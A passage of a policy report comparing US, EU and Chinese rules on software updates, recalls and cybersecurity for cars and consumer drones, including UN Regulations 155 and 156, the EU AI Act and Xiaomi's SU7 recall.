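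The FCC has proposed to make the waiver permanent. On 27 October 2026 the law firm Wiley wrote in its *Covered List Roundup* that permanent rules for equipment authorised before it was listed were still pending. If the waiver expired without a replacement, a maker that found a flaw in 2029 might be unable to fix it legally.

Permission to update a drone also doesn't oblige the maker to update it. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to stop imports and sales of previously authorised equipment from nine companies, including the agricultural drone maker XAG. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) stresses that owners could keep using equipment they had already bought. But a company that can no longer sell drones in the United States has less reason to keep writing updates for its customers there, and no US rule requires it to retrain a model for them.

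## What Europe and China require

In the European Union, a carmaker needs official approval before selling a new model, and sometimes before changing the software in cars already on the road. China also controls driver-assistance updates, and in 2025 Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 cars there because their software might not recognise certain hazards. Neither the EU nor China has a clear rule about altered road signs. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial inputs, but it applies to cars and drones only indirectly.

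### What a carmaker must show before a sale

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in later if something goes wrong. In Europe, a national authority examines each new type of vehicle before it goes on sale, a process called type approval. Many of the requirements come from UN regulations, which the EU, Britain and Japan apply but the United States does not.

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to slides by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. Under the text in force, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the authority assesses both the company and the vehicle.

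The company must show that it can identify risks, test its vehicles, watch for attacks after the sale and deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe". The regulation does not set a number of days. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

For each vehicle type, the maker must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers its suppliers' parts. It must protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test those protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle. It must refuse approval if the maker skipped the risk assessment or did too little testing.

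The regulation also requires the vehicle to record data that helps investigators analyse an attack. NHTSA had to ask Fiat Chrysler whether its cars could do this. But the regulation doesn't require the data to include camera images, which an investigator would need to spot an altered sign.

After approval, the carmaker must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. The authority can order it to correct any that don't. If the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the carmaker's certificate, and the vehicle types that depend on that certificate may then lose their approval. A carmaker that can't sell its main model has a much stronger reason to cooperate than one facing NHTSA's daily fines.

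Withdrawing approval doesn't repair the cars that people already own, so authorities rely on the EU's general vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, to get them fixed. A maker whose vehicles pose a serious risk must inform the authorities immediately and correct the problem, by a recall if necessary. National authorities can also order a recall themselves, and the European Commission can fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

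A flaw in a driving model could still go unreported for a long time. If a researcher showed a carmaker in January that its cars miss a certain altered sign, and the carmaker decided the risk wasn't serious, it could wait until its annual report to disclose the flaw. If the carmaker decided the flaw wasn't a security matter, it might leave the flaw out of that report too.

### Whether the threat list covers an altered sign

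Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists dozens of threats that every maker must consider, along with protections against them. The list has no entry for inputs that mislead a trained model, such as an altered stop sign. Three entries cover similar threats, but their protections don't suit an altered sign.

| Entry | Threat | Listed protection | Why it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | False messages from an impersonator | Check that messages are authentic | A camera can't check who put up a sign |
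| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Secure any system with remote access | The attacker never connects to the car |
| 32.1 | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The attacker touches only the sign |

Entry 32.1 is the closest, since its example, a magnet that misleads a sensor on the gearbox, resembles a sticker that misleads a camera. The most useful protection in the annex is comparing data from several sources, which is the idea behind the map check for stop signs. The regulation suggests it for a different threat, the falsification of a vehicle's records.

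The list is only a minimum. Makers must also assess "any other relevant risk" and find other suitable protection where the listed ones aren't enough. An authority could ask a carmaker how its model handles altered signs. The carmaker could hardly claim the risk was unknown, since two EU bodies published the report by Dede and colleagues on this subject in 2021.

A carmaker might instead argue that the regulation covers only "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and that a camera which accurately records a false sign is working properly. Mobileye's executives said much the same about their own device. The broader reading seems better, because the regulation also protects the vehicle's functions and its magnet example involves no hacking. But a carmaker and an authority could disagree about this for years, and a new entry in the annex would settle the question.

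No such entry seems to be planned. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises several proposals from spring 2026 to amend Regulation 155. Britain wants the annex to cover attackers who break into a robotaxi operator's computers and send commands to its cars. None of the summaries mentions altered signs.

### When an update needs approval

The original 2021 text of *UN Regulation No. 156*, which covers software updates, requires the maker to record the purpose of every update, the systems it may affect, the vehicles it is meant for and whether the maker sought approval. A European authority could therefore ask for much of the information that NHTSA lacked about Tesla's poor-visibility update.

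The maker first decides whether an update affects any system that the authority has approved. It must notify the authority of any change to the vehicle's technical performance, and the authority can accept the change or require a new test report. Zastrow explains that an update relevant to the approval needs an extension of that approval or a new one before it reaches cars on the road. A new music app wouldn't normally need either, but changes to automatic braking or lane keeping might, because UN regulations set requirements for those systems.

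Retraining is a difficult case. The maker has to consider, among other things, whether its earlier test results still cover the updated vehicle. Retraining can have unexpected side effects, so a strict engineer would say the old results no longer count. The maker has an incentive to be less strict, and the authority may not see the maker's reasoning unless it asks for the records.

Someone may find a flaw in a car long after its maker has stopped building that model. A proposal from May 2026 would make clear that the maker can still seek approval for updates to such cars. It could have applied to the 2016 Teslas in McAfee's tests, but no one offered to repair them.

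Regulation 155 covers attacks, so ordinary driving errors fall under other rules. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, requires a yearly report and a check of the maker's safety management every three years until production ends. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation for automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185. UN News (2026) reports that makers will need audited safety management and must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after sale.

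The new regulation relies more on a safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of a March meeting. This approach suits trained models, which may pass a fixed test but fail in conditions it didn't cover. It also demands more of the authority's staff, who must judge whether a company's safety case is convincing.

### Which EU laws apply to cars and which to drones

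The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that connect to a network or another device. Article 2, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation and products certified under its aviation law. Regulation 155 already applies to cars. Ordinary consumer drones have no aviation certificate, so the act should apply to them.

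Makers have had to report under the act since 11 September 2026. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a maker that learns of an attack on a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and to ENISA. The duty also covers products put on sale before the rest of the act takes effect.

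These deadlines are far shorter than anything US law requires of consumer drone makers, but they start only after a real attack. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the definition, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. The *FlyTrap* researchers, who made consumer drones crash in tests, were not malicious, so their results wouldn't start the 24-hour deadline. A malicious attack on a stranger's drone could start it, if the maker heard about the attack and accepted that a weakness in the drone's tracking model was a vulnerability.

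Most of the act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will then need a disclosure policy and will have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. No US rule requires this for consumer drones.

Europe also has a recall duty for these drones. Under Delegated Regulation 2019/945, new drones for low-risk flying carry a class mark. Even in the class for drones under 250 grams, a drone that is following automatically must stay within 50 metres of the pilot, who must be able to regain control. A maker that discovers its drone doesn't meet the requirements for its class must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities immediately if it poses a risk. It is unclear whether a drone that someone can lure into a crash breaks any of these requirements, but an agency exists that could decide.

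The AI Act addresses the problem most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have protection, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. But the act mostly leaves cars and drones to their own sectors' laws. The Commission must take Article 15 into account when it writes certain new rules for vehicles and aircraft. Until it does, a carmaker has no direct duty under that article to protect its sign-reading system.

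An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as those covered by ordinary safety legislation. Cars and drones belong to a separate group of products, so the full duties will not apply to them on either date.

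The amendment takes a firmer approach to industrial machinery. It moved machinery into the same group as cars, but *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must write the AI requirements into machinery law, with effect by August 2028. Those requirements include reporting serious incidents. For aviation, the amendment only extended the duty to take the technical requirements into account. It set no deadline and did not mention incident reports.

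The new Product Liability Directive covers cars and drones, and treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if it seems likely. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply a software update needed to keep the product safe.

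The directive deals with sabotage more clearly than US defect law. A maker's liability does not shrink when someone else contributed to the damage, so the victim of a crash at an altered stop sign could sue the carmaker as well as the vandal. She would still have to show that the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the carmaker would reply that nobody can expect a car to read every vandalised sign.

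| EU rules | Cars | Consumer drones | Deadline for telling the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes | No | At least every 12 months |
| General product rules | Regulation 2018/858 | Regulation 2019/945 | Immediately, for a serious risk from a car or a risk from a non-compliant drone |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Yes | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix |
| AI Act | Indirectly | Mostly indirectly | No direct deadline for high-risk systems in this group |
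| Product Liability Directive | New products | New products | None, since victims go to court |

### China's rules on updates

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides which car models companies may sell, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees recalls. On 28 February 2025 the two published a joint notice on driver assistance, recalls and over-the-air updates.

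Under the notice, a carmaker must file an update with MIIT before sending it to customers. The maker needs permission first if the update changes important technical characteristics of an approved model or adds automated driving. An update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall, so the maker must file a recall plan with SAMR. The notice also forbids makers from using updates to conceal defects.

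In April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, MIIT met with carmakers. Reuters reported that the ministry told them not to test and improve driver assistance on customers' cars through remote updates without approval. This is stricter than the US approach, which lets Tesla send customers new versions of its software without NHTSA's approval.

### Xiaomi's recall of the SU7

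On 19 September 2025 SAMR announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 standard-version SU7 electric cars built between 6 February 2024 and 30 August 2025. According to the announcement, the car's motorway driver assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or respond to "extreme special scenarios" in some circumstances, which could increase the risk of a collision if the driver didn't step in. The remedy was a free over-the-air update.

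Three students died on 29 March 2025 when an SU7 hit a concrete barrier at motorway roadworks in Anhui province. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow. The driver took over, and the car struck the barrier seconds later at about 97 km/h. The defect description is broad enough to cover such a crash, but it doesn't establish what caused this one.

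Xiaomi filed the recall plan, and SAMR published it and had the power to supervise the work. As with Waymo's voluntary school bus recall, the filing doesn't show how much pressure the regulator applied beforehand. But after the February notice, Xiaomi could hardly present a safety repair as an ordinary update.

The Xiaomi recall is unusual because the stated defect includes poor recognition. When Tesla recalled about 1.6 million cars in China in January 2024, the stated problem was that drivers might misuse its steering assistance, much as in the US Autopilot recall. The Xiaomi case shows that a regulator can accept poor recognition as grounds for a recall, even when a human driver is responsible for supervising the car.

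However, the description is too vague to be much use to anyone else. Owners can't tell which scenarios to watch for, and an independent tester wouldn't know what to test after the update. The standard SU7 lacks the lidar that the more expensive versions have, but the description doesn't mention the choice of sensors, so it gives no basis for blaming the cameras. If the fix included retraining, an outsider couldn't judge from the description how well it worked.

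### How the three systems compare

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a recall | Usually the maker; NHTSA can order one | Usually the maker; national authorities can order one | Usually the maker; SAMR can order one |
| How soon the authority learns of a flaw | 5 working days after the maker decides there is a defect | Immediately for a serious risk; otherwise possibly not until the annual security report | 5 working days after the maker confirms a defect |
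| Whether an update needs approval first | No | If it affects the vehicle's approval | If it changes important characteristics or adds automated driving; others need filing |

In all three systems, each deadline depends on the maker first recognising that it has a problem. China's filing rule partly avoids this weakness. Even if a carmaker insists that its driving model has no defect, MIIT should learn that the company is changing the model and can ask why. NHTSA usually has to find out for itself, or send a long list of questions as it did to Tesla.

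### For and against prior approval

An authority that reviews an update in advance can catch a dangerous change before it reaches thousands of cars. A reviewer might have caught the error in Waymo's August 2025 release, but only by thinking to ask for tests with stopped school buses. Reviewers are even less likely to anticipate the particular stickers an attacker will choose.

The main drawback is delay, because UN Regulations 155 and 156 set no deadline for the authority's answer and the flawed software stays on the road while the maker waits. In the invented example of 500,000 cars, ordinary misread stop signs caused 36 or 37 crashes a year, or about one every ten days. If a fix would prevent all of them, a 30-day wait for approval would lead to about three crashes.

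Now suppose a bad update would double crashes, and the maker would need 90 days to notice and reverse it. Stopping that update would prevent nine crashes. On these figures, reviewing urgent fixes in advance is worthwhile only if the authority stops more than one bad update for every three good fixes it delays. Few authorities could expect to do that well. The calculation is different for an update that only adds a feature, because drivers are no less safe while they wait for it.

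Carmakers may also respond to slow approvals by sending fewer updates, leaving small errors in place for longer. The reliability of an approval also depends on the authority that gives it. Germany reported a case in which one country's authority had certified a company's management system and another country's had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. In 2026 five European countries, including Germany, proposed that the same authority should certify the management system and approve the vehicle.

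The best arrangement is probably to require approval for new driving features but let makers send urgent safety fixes at once, provided they notify the authority the same day and submit test results soon afterwards. Some companies would be tempted to call every update urgent, so the authority would need the power to reverse updates and penalise false claims of urgency.

Switching off a dangerous feature should be at least as quick. Under Regulation 156, a maker has to assess whether an update disables functions defined in law, so even switching a feature off could raise a question about approval. A robotaxi operator can avoid the problem by keeping its cars in the depot, but a carmaker cannot hold back cars that its customers are already driving.
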